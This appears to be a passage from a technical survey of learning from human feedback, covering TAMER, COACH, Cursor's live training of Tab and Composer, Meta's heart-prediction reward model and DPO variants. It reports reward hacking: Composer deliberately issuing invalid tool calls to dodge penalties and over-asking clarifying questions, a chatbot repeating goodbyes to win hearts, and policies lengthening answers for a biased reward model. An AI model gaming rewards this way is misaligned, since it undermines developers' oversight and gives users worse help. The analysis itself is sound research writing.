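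TAMER trains a reward model even though a human trainer is present to give rewards. The model is useful because the trainer reacts only to what the agent has already done. To choose among 20 places to drop a Tetris piece, the agent needs 20 predictions, and nobody could rate all 20 options before the piece landed. The model can also score situations that haven't come up before, and it keeps working after the trainer leaves. So a reward model can be worth training because it generalizes, even when human judgments are quick and plentiful.

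Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared an average of 66 lines in their third game. One earlier learning program needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Programs that searched for a good policy without modeling rewards had learned nothing after 500 games, but they eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game. Human feedback helped the agents learn faster at first, but they peaked much lower. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

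Tetris agents made less than one move per second, so it was clear which move the trainer meant. In Mountain Car, a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, acting about every 0.15 seconds. By the time a trainer presses a key, the car has taken several more actions. TAMER therefore spreads the credit for each key press over recent actions. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that reactions take between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

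### COACH: using feedback as the advantage

COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues developed after their experiment with the virtual dog, has no model of the trainer. It puts the trainer's feedback $f$ into the policy gradient where other algorithms put an estimate of the advantage:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum.

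MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller. People usually take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so COACH assigned each signal to the action from six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds before. To cover slower reactions, it also kept a fading record of earlier actions, called an eligibility trace:

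$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-6} \mid s_{t-6}), \qquad \Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, e$$

$\lambda$ sets how quickly the weight on past actions decays. For feedback of +1 or −1 it was 0.95, so an action's weight halved about every 0.45 seconds. For +4 it was 0.9999, and halving took nearly four minutes, so a single press of the +4 button could reward a long sequence of actions.

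The robot learned five behaviors, each in under two minutes:

- Follow a pink ball.
- Approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- Turn away from the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- Go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder.
- Go to the cylinder.

For the last behavior, the trainer borrowed a technique from animal training. They taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4. Afterward, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

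The robot could take about 3,600 actions in two minutes, so the trainer could not have judged each one separately. The robot still learned because the behaviors were simple and the researchers had designed image features for these two objects. The trainer was also one of the researchers, so the test doesn't show how well other people would train the robot.

Later work removed the need for hand-designed features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) used a version of COACH to train agents in Minecraft from raw images, with 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback per task. Part of the network learned to compress and reconstruct game images before the trainer gave any feedback, so the feedback only had to train the remaining layers. The algorithm also stored and reused the feedback, using importance ratios to correct for changes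 in the policy.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) show in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original COACH algorithm can settle on a poor policy when immediate rewards should count for more than later ones. They prove that a modified version converges whether trainers give rewards, right-or-wrong judgments, or advantages. But the proofs assume that a trainer sticks to one type of feedback, and people may not be that consistent.

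### When praise stops or never ends

Trainers tend to give less feedback as the agent improves. They may be tired or see no need to keep praising something the agent already does well. As with the virtual dog, an algorithm that treats this silence as a reward of zero could unlearn good behavior. COACH avoids this because feedback of 0 leaves the policy unchanged. TAMER also ignores silence, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

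However, with TAMER, weak praise can discourage the action it was meant to reward. Suppose that after many quick button presses, TAMER predicts feedback of 10 for standing still and 5 for moving forward. The robot stands still and the trainer presses +1 once. TAMER then lowers its prediction for standing still toward 1. If the prediction drops below 5, the robot starts moving, even though the trainer has just approved of standing still. MacGlashan and colleagues consistently produced this kind of unlearning with TAMER on the TurtleBot. With COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

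Too much praise can also cause problems. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) looked at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or Mountain Car. All but one gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the exception gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly praise to agents that couldn't clear ten lines in a game. If trainers give this much praise, an agent that maximizes its total reward can go in circles collecting it forever instead of reaching the goal. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem, and other researchers have called it a positive reward cycle.

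Whether circling pays depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much future rewards count. A reward that comes $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. In one of Knox and Stone's tasks, the shortest path to the goal takes 19 steps, and reaching it ends the episode. If the trainer gives 1 point for each step on this path and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the path is worth

$$\sum_{k=0}^{18} 0.99^k = 17.4.$$

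With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a loop that earns an average of only 0.5 points per step is worth $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$, so the agent prefers to circle. TAMER sets $\gamma$ to 0, so its agent considers only the trainer's next reaction and takes the step that the trainer likes best.

Knox and Stone tested for the problem using models of the feedback that 19 trainers gave in Mountain Car. When these models served as reward functions, all 19 resulting agents performed as badly as possible with $\gamma$ at 1, and 18 did with $\gamma$ at 0.99. The trainers had given their feedback to agents that ignored future rewards, so they had no chance to discourage circling. Ordinary RLHF for language models avoids the problem because it rewards each answer only once, so the model can't collect more reward by looping.

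### Cursor Tab

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model behind Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. In 2025, Cursor trained the model using acceptances and rejections as live rewards, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

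The model also has to learn when to show nothing, because bad suggestions are distracting. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The expected reward is positive only if $p$ is above 25%. The model should therefore show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, where the expected reward is 0.15, but show nothing if the chance is 10%, where it is −0.15. A developer who wanted a different threshold $\tau$ could give a reward of $1-\tau$ for acceptance and $-\tau$ for rejection.

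Cursor preferred to train its Tab model to stop producing bad suggestions, though it could have trained a separate model to predict acceptance and used it to hide weak suggestions. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had a filter in 2022 that scored each situation from 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. The filter blocked suggestions when the score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score predicted acceptance, which would make the filter a small reward model.

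To keep its data on-policy, Cursor releases each new version to users before the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, whereas 100 raters would need ten minutes for a batch of 512 answers. At Cursor's rate, 1,000 updates would take two to three months. But each update can use far more data. Tab receives about 25 million requests in 1.5 hours. If one request in ten led to a suggestion, users would supply 2.5 million verdicts, which would cost $250,000 at 10 cents each. The model also serves customers during the wait, so less of that time is wasted than in ordinary training.

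Three of the premises are therefore much weaker here. Users supply more judgments than raters could, the delay is tolerable because each batch is large, and random errors largely average out over millions of verdicts. Judgments still have to generalize to new code, but Cursor relies on the policy for this.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer bad suggestions. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept 25 and reject 54 instead of 75. Jackson and colleagues don't give the acceptance rate itself.

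### Composer and its two reward hacks

Cursor later applied the same idea to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands to complete programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if there are no serious regressions.

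Composer's developers also train it in simulated coding environments, but they argue that a user is much harder to simulate than a computer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell whether its environment is fake, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. Cursor still used a simulated version of its tools to help train Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

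Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live test. With real-time training, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. The improvements are modest, and Jackson and colleagues report no margins of error.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward. It has to issue tool calls to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a negative reward. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1. An attempt with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, but a discarded example has no effect on training, just like a reward of 0. The same incentive teaches Tab to stay silent, but Cursor didn't intend it here. The company fixed the problem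 by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

The other exploit was to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty by asking. Clarifying questions are helpful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking them, and its rate of editing fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

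Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training but also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get things done. If the reward captures what users want, they write, a higher reward means a better model by definition. But in both cases it didn't. The errors came from the rules Cursor used to turn behavior into numbers, so asking real people didn't prevent them.

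Composer may also rely on learned judges. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how Cursor identifies messages that express dissatisfaction, but finding them among billions of tokens probably requires another model.

### One heart per thousand messages

Meta's chatbot also had many users, but they left a heart, or "Love" reaction, on only about 0.1% of its messages, which was too rare for live training in small batches. If users had supplied the rewards in the run that Han and colleagues describe, with one answer to each of the 128 prompts in a step, a heart would have appeared about once every eight steps. In most steps, every answer would have received the same reward of zero, and the policy would have had nothing to learn from.

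The researchers therefore trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million examples chosen so that 10% had hearts. Those 100,000 hearts are about as many as users would leave on 100 million messages. The reward model could estimate the chance of a heart for any answer, including the 999 in 1,000 that would not receive one.

The model's predictions for ten earlier chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the live rate of hearts. Meta hadn't trained any of those chatbots directly to earn hearts, so this result doesn't show that the predictions stay accurate once a policy optimizes for them. Han and colleagues tested that separately by showing users their three versions with different weights on predicted hearts, for at least a million prompts each:

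| Weight on hearts | Rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The chatbot got the extra hearts by becoming more cheerful and ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye again and again. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

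This hack arose because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely to receive one. The reward model learned this correlation, but not whether saying goodbye causes people to leave a heart. Live reward would have tested this, because users who weren't ready to leave could have withheld their hearts. It might not have removed the habit, though, since some users may like a warm goodbye. Han and colleagues don't report how much of the 28% increase came from goodbyes.

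### The conditions for live reward

Live reward works best when feedback is a by-product of normal use, arrives often and quickly, and clearly refers to one action. Tab meets all three conditions. A programmer has to accept or ignore each suggestion to continue working, and the decision is about that suggestion alone.

The other systems all have drawbacks. A COACH trainer reacts quickly and often, but has to give the robot their full attention, which is practical for two minutes but not for a training run that lasts weeks. Meta's users give hearts in the course of normal use, but too rarely, and a heart may express a feeling about the whole conversation. Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but that feedback may reflect many earlier decisions. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to make feedback less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished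 result.

Few developers have enough users to meet these conditions. In October 2025, the team behind RLinf, an open-source training framework, reproduced Cursor's method with a plugin for a code editor. According to *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), the plugin recorded a rejection if the user made other edits or didn't press Tab within 10 seconds. But the team had too little traffic to train on real reactions, so it had the AI model DeepSeek-V3.1 grade the suggestions instead. Training raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 4.5 to 6.9 on a ten-point scale, higher than the score of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. DeepSeek-V3.1 also graded the test, so the result shows that the training system works but not that programmers would prefer the trained model's suggestions.

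Live use also limits the choice of algorithm. A user normally sees one suggestion per request, so RLinf could not use GRPO, which needs several answers per prompt. It instead used a version of PPO without a network to predict the expected reward, which made the updates noisier.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes another approach, in which deployed models learn from text feedback they encounter during use, without human labels or simulated environments. Models could then learn from interactions in which nobody presses a button to give a simple verdict, but this is a research proposal, not a description of a commercial product.

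### Risk and consent

Policy gradient training requires trying different actions to find out which ones work, and with live reward those actions are tried on users. A bad suggestion from Cursor's Tab wastes a moment, but Composer can damage a file or run the wrong command. Cursor's tests before each release reduce this risk, but only for the failures they cover. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, someone could be hurt before their reaction reached the training data.

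With a reward model, the policy can make most of its mistakes before anyone relies on it. This is a reason to use one regardless of the cost, speed or consistency of human judgment. Meta still had to test its chatbots on the public, but it tested finished versions. Live training would have also exposed users to the intermediate versions.

Consent is also less clear than with paid raters, who know they are judging outputs. A programmer who ignores a suggestion may not realize that this trains the model, and the surrounding code may be confidential. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss consent in their accounts of Tab and Composer, though users may still have had a choice. RLinf suggests starting with users who opt in to trying new models. That would be fairer but would provide less data, and the volunteers' preferences might differ from those of other users.

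Users can also give misleading feedback on purpose. Han and colleagues note that feedback from the public is occasionally adversarial. A developer who trains a reward model can inspect the feedback before using it, but frequent live updates leave less time to notice an attack.

### What acceptance measures

People accept suggestions for reasons other than quality. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a coding assistant whose users accepted 4.9% of suggestions when they appeared without delay, 15.4% when the developers added a fixed delay, and 18.6% when the delay adapted to each user's behavior. The three phases ran one after another, so other changes may have contributed, but the size of the increase suggests that timing matters a great deal. A model trained on acceptance could therefore learn to time its suggestions better without writing better code.

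A simple acceptance reward also favors small, safe suggestions. With Tab's simplified reward, a ten-line suggestion that users accept 60% of the time is worth 0.35 on average. Ten one-line suggestions that they accept 90% of the time are worth 0.65 each, or 6.5 in total, even if the ten-line suggestion saves more work. Cursor's actual reward accounts for the size of a suggestion.

Users also accept code before they know how well it works. If a programmer accepts a suggestion and finds a bug in it a week later, the model has already received its reward. Checking whether an edit stays in the code, as Cursor does for Composer, gives better evidence of quality but takes longer, so developers may have to give up some of that evidence to get feedback quickly enough for live training.

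For a chatbot, users' approval can be an even worse measure of quality. Meta's reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and training on its predictions increased hearts most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. A 10-point increase in the percentage of messages that a user hearted on their first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. But people may return to a chatbot because they enjoy talking to it, whether or not its answers are correct. The GPT-4o rollback also showed that users can approve of a model that flatters them.

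## Direct preference methods: learning without a separate reward model

Live reward replaces the reward model with people who give rewards during training. The best-known direct preference method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs neither a separate reward model nor people during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer can train the policy on recorded comparisons with a single loss function and no reinforcement learning. Their derivation shows that DPO still amortizes human judgment, but in the policy instead of a reward model.

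### From a reward to a policy and back

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to maximize reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big]$$

For a fixed reward, the best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

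$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the formula, solve it for $r$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so no other policy does better.

The formula is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues instead used it in reverse, to write the reward in terms of its best policy:

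$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The unknown $Z(x)$ is still there, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Now put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and write $s_\theta = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for its implicit reward. The DPO loss is then

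$$\text{loss}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward as the score.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start and the other answer 0.37 times as likely. The natural logarithms of these ratios are about +2 and −1, so the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1. The gap is 0.3, so the policy predicts a 57% chance that a person will prefer the first answer.

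The update for this comparison is

$$\beta\,(1-q)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

where $q$ is the predicted chance of the choice that the person made, here 57%. It makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, and it is larger when the prediction was worse. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. If people choose the first answer with probability $p$, the average push toward it is proportional to $p - q$, so it stops once the prediction matches how people choose. If 73% of people prefer the first answer, the two log ratios have to differ by 10 before that happens.

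The derivation assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the exact formula also comes from optimizing over all possible policies, but a real network can represent only some of them.

### Amortization without a reward model

In offline DPO, people compare answers before training, so the developer pays for these judgments once and needs no more during training. The judgments train the policy directly instead of a separate reward model, and the policy then produces answers without further human input. DPO therefore still amortizes the cost of human judgments. Swamy and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model reach the same policy if optimization is perfect and their networks match.

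DPO also takes less compute than RLHF because the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training, the step that takes most of the time in RLHF. In tests by Rafailov and colleagues on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat existing methods at summarization and single-turn dialogue.

Offline DPO doesn't check new answers during training. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so log ratios of −5 for the preferred answer and −8 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −1. But a log ratio of −5 means the preferred answer has become 148 times less likely than it was at the start. Both answers have lost probability to answers that nobody compared. In RLHF, the policy would write some of these answers and the reward model would score them, but with offline DPO the developer might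 not discover them until after training. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work on this fall in the implicit reward of preferred answers during training.

DPO may also need more labels. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studied a simplified setting in which rewards depend on $d_R$ features and policies on $d_P$. If the model can represent the true reward, the errors due to limited data are on the order of

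$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \ \text{ for RLHF} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \ \text{ for DPO.}$$

With $\beta$ set to about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, DPO's error becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. A policy with four times as many features as the reward would then need about four times as many comparisons to reach the same error. But if the reward model can't represent the true reward, RLHF has an extra error that more data won't remove. A developer using DPO can shrink the corresponding error by lowering $\beta$ as the data grow.

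### Using the implicit reward on new answers

A developer can use the implicit reward to score new answers without another network. *SAIL* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes methods in which a DPO-trained model labels its own new samples and trains on those labels. This is appealing for images because preference data are harder to collect for them than for text. The policy then serves as a reward model in practice as well as in theory, so the accuracy of the implicit reward matters.

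In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same comparisons, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On data similar to the training data, the explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, about what chance would give. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of them, and the implicit reward model's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

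The difference may sound small, but it affected the policy. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO, which raised its win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. They then had the model write new answers, labeled these with one of the two rewards, and trained the model on the labels. After two rounds, the win rate was 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward. The policy improved using its own scores, but the separate reward model raised the win rate by almost four times as much.

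These results partly conflict with later ones from Razin and colleagues, who found that explicit reward models also led on familiar chat data but fell behind on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues tested chat, instructions and summaries but not code or reasoning, which may explain why they did not see explicit models fall behind. Razin and colleagues also found that explicit reward models separated good and bad answers by a wider margin. On new chat answers, the average gap was 1.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for implicit models. They consider this another advantage for reinforcement learning, which progresses slowly when rewards are nearly equal.

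### Online DPO needs a judge again

The other solution is to compare new answers as the policy writes them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual form of online DPO. At every step, the policy writes new answers, a reward model picks the best and worst, and the DPO loss compares the two. Swamy and colleagues used a reward model this way in their summary experiments. This keeps the simple loss but brings back the reward model that DPO was supposed to remove.

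A person could supply the comparison instead, which would make online DPO a form of live querying. At the first step, the policy is identical to the starting model, so it predicts a 50% chance that either response is preferred. The update is then $\beta$ times the policy gradient from a live comparison with rewards of +½ for the preferred response and −½ for the other. The two methods diverge later, because DPO makes smaller updates on comparisons whose outcome the policy already predicts.

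Asking people also brings back the cost and the delay. The three online DPO runs in the AERO experiments used 192,000 judgments. At the Skywork prices, human judgments would have cost $19,000 to $134,000, and the Skywork team would have needed more than a year to make them. An AI judge at 1 cent per pair would have cost $1,920.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses an AI judge. The policy writes two answers, a language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that choice. Human feedback would have been too expensive for this, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). In several tasks, human evaluators preferred the results to those of both offline direct methods and RLHF. Guo and colleagues could also change what the judge favored by rewriting its instructions,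 whereas a trained reward model would need new labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* applies the same idea to reinforcement learning by taking the reward directly from a language model.

### Offline, semi-online and online training

Lanchantin and colleagues tested how much fresh answers matter. Besides the mathematics results in the section on latency, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on requests that users had sent to ChatGPT. A program checked the mathematics, and a public reward model scored the answers to general requests. The table gives accuracy on a mathematics test and scores on two instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge:

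| Training method | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, new answers from an updated policy every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and both were far better than offline DPO. Semi-online DPO usually came close to them. Its Arena-Hard score looks low here, but it scored 59.4 against online DPO's 60.1 when an older GPT-4 model was the judge. Fresh answers therefore mattered much more than the choice between DPO and a policy gradient method.

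A policy trained with online DPO can still exploit flaws in the reward model that judges its answers. The reward model gave higher scores to long answers, so the policy's answers to general requests grew longer during training. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when they chose which version of the policy to keep. Training only on general requests also cut accuracy on the mathematics test from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both general requests and mathematics reached 57.3% on that test and scored slightly better on general requests than training on those alone.

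DPO and GRPO also performed similarly in an experiment on planning. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent followed plans from a language model and succeeded 21% of the time with a DPO-trained planner and 18% with a GRPO-trained one. The paper suggests that DPO did better because the size of the rewards varied greatly between instructions, while DPO depends only on which plan is better.

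No person compared answers during training in these experiments or in Google DeepMind's test, where online updates worked better with a reward model than without one.

### Why fresh comparisons teach more

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, offer a theory of why online DPO needs fewer comparisons. They measure how poorly the starting policy's answers represent what the ideal policy would write with a number $C$, which is large when the starting policy rarely writes the kinds of answers that matter. To bring the error in the policy's parameters down to $\varepsilon$, offline DPO needs at least on the order of

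$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons. Online DPO needs only the larger of

$$\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad C \log \frac{R}{\varepsilon},$$

where $R$ limits how far the ideal policy can be from the starting one. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 100,000 comparisons offline and about 3,900 online, ignoring constants and some logarithms. The first batch is equally uninformative for both methods. But online DPO uses it to move the policy closer to the ideal, so the next batch contains more useful answers.

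The proof covers only simple policies and a judge whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If the judge's preferences are wrong, the policy still converges to them. The method needs fewer labels, which matters most when people provide them. However, Kim and colleagues note that developers usually collect the data in advance because human feedback is expensive and slow.

They also propose a method that needs just two rounds of comparisons. Half of the answers in each round come from the current policy, and half from a fixed set chosen before training to be as informative as possible. This would suit human raters, since training would stop for them only twice. But building the fixed set requires a separate calculation for every prompt, and the proof again covers only simple policies.

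Kim and colleagues advise against updating the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, along with the policy. In the college example, with $\beta$ at 1, one round of training turns even odds into the 80-20 split among users, or 4 to 1. If that policy becomes the reference for the next round, the odds multiply by four again, and after five rounds they are 1,024 to 1. This has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by five. Yet in the mathematics experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, answers became very short and accuracy fell when the reference stayed fixed. Both findings may be right, because drifting far from the starting model is less dangerous when a program checks the answers.

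### Estimating the gradient from comparisons alone

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, remove the reward model and keep people in the training loop. "Zeroth-order" means that the method estimates a slope by trying two nearby points instead of calculating a derivative. One update goes as follows:

1. Pick a random direction $v$ of length 1 and make a copy of the policy with its parameters moved from $\theta$ to $\theta + \mu v$, where $\mu$ is a small number.
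2. Have the policy and its copy each perform the task $N$ times, and pair up the results.
3. Show each pair to $M$ people, and record the share $p$ who prefer the copy's result.
4. Convert each share into a reward gap, $\sigma^{-1}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and average the gaps over all pairs.
5. Multiply the average by $\frac{d}{\mu}\,v$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, and move $\theta$ a small step along the result.

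Step 4 runs the earlier DPO example backward. If 574 out of 1,000 people prefer the copy's result, the reward gap is 0.3.

The policy with two answers shows why this works. Answer A deserves a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. At $\theta = 0$, the policy gives A half the time. Moving $\theta$ to 0.4 in the copy raises the chance of A to 59.9%, so the copy's average reward is 0.099 higher. Dividing that increase by 0.4 gives 0.247, close to the true gradient of 0.25.

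The method needs many people per pair because a single person's choice makes $p$ either 0 or 1, and the formula in step 4 gives an infinite gap for either value. Zhang and Ying keep $p$ away from 0 and 1, but the estimate is still biased when $M$ is small.

They prove that the expected squared length of the gradient, at a randomly chosen point in training, is at most on the order of

$$\frac{Hd}{T} + \frac{d^2\sqrt{\log M}}{\sqrt{M}} + \frac{H d^{3/2}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

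after $T$ updates on a task with $H$ steps. The first term shrinks with more updates, the second with more people per pair, and the third with more pairs. A gradient near zero means that small changes no longer help, but a very different policy might still be much better. Bringing the expression down to $\varepsilon$ takes a total number of human judgments on the order of

$$TMN = \frac{d^8 H^3}{\varepsilon^5} \log \frac{d}{\varepsilon}.$$

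Doubling the number of parameters multiplies this upper bound on the number of judgments by more than 256. For a policy with 8 billion parameters, $d^8$ alone is about $10^{79}$. The method may need far fewer judgments in practice, but the proof gives no reason to expect that people could train a language model this way.

The experiments were tiny by comparison. An agent with a 100-parameter policy collected rewards on a five-by-five grid. Each move went in the opposite direction 40% of the time. Every update used 1,000 pairs and 1,000 simulated evaluators per pair, or a million judgments. At 10 cents each, human judgments would cost $100,000 per update. The final policy earned 1.94 points on average, compared with 1.80 for PPO with a reward model, 1.71 for online DPO and −4.13 for offline DPO. The margins of error were 0.09, so the lead over PPO is uncertain. With a different model of how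 people choose and only 100 evaluators per pair, the method still led PPO by 2.02 to 1.63, but its performance varied more during training.

DPO was at a disadvantage here because its derivation assumes that an action always has the same result. That holds for writing text, because the next state is the text so far plus one more token, but not for a robot in the wind or an agent whose tools return unpredictable results. The zeroth-order method doesn't need this assumption, and it can use models of human choice other than Bradley-Terry.

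Zhang and Ying acknowledge that the number of queries may make their method impractical. They suggest reusing judgments from earlier updates or replacing the people with an AI judge. The table compares the methods by whom the developer asks and where the judgments end up:

| Method | Who judges | When | Where the judgments end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a fixed reward model | People | Before training | Reward model, then policy |
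| RLHF with an updated reward model | People, on selected outputs | Throughout training | Reward model, then policy |
| Live reward, as in COACH or Cursor Tab | Trainers or users | During training | Policy |
| Offline DPO | People | Before training | Policy |
| DPO with implicit rewards | People first, then the policy itself | Before training, then between rounds | Policy |
| Online DPO with a reward model | People first, then the reward model | Before training, then at each step | Reward model, then policy |
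| Online DPO with an AI judge | A language model | At each step | Policy |
| Online DPO with live human judges | People | At each step | Policy |
| Zeroth-order policy gradient | Many people per pair | At each update | Policy |
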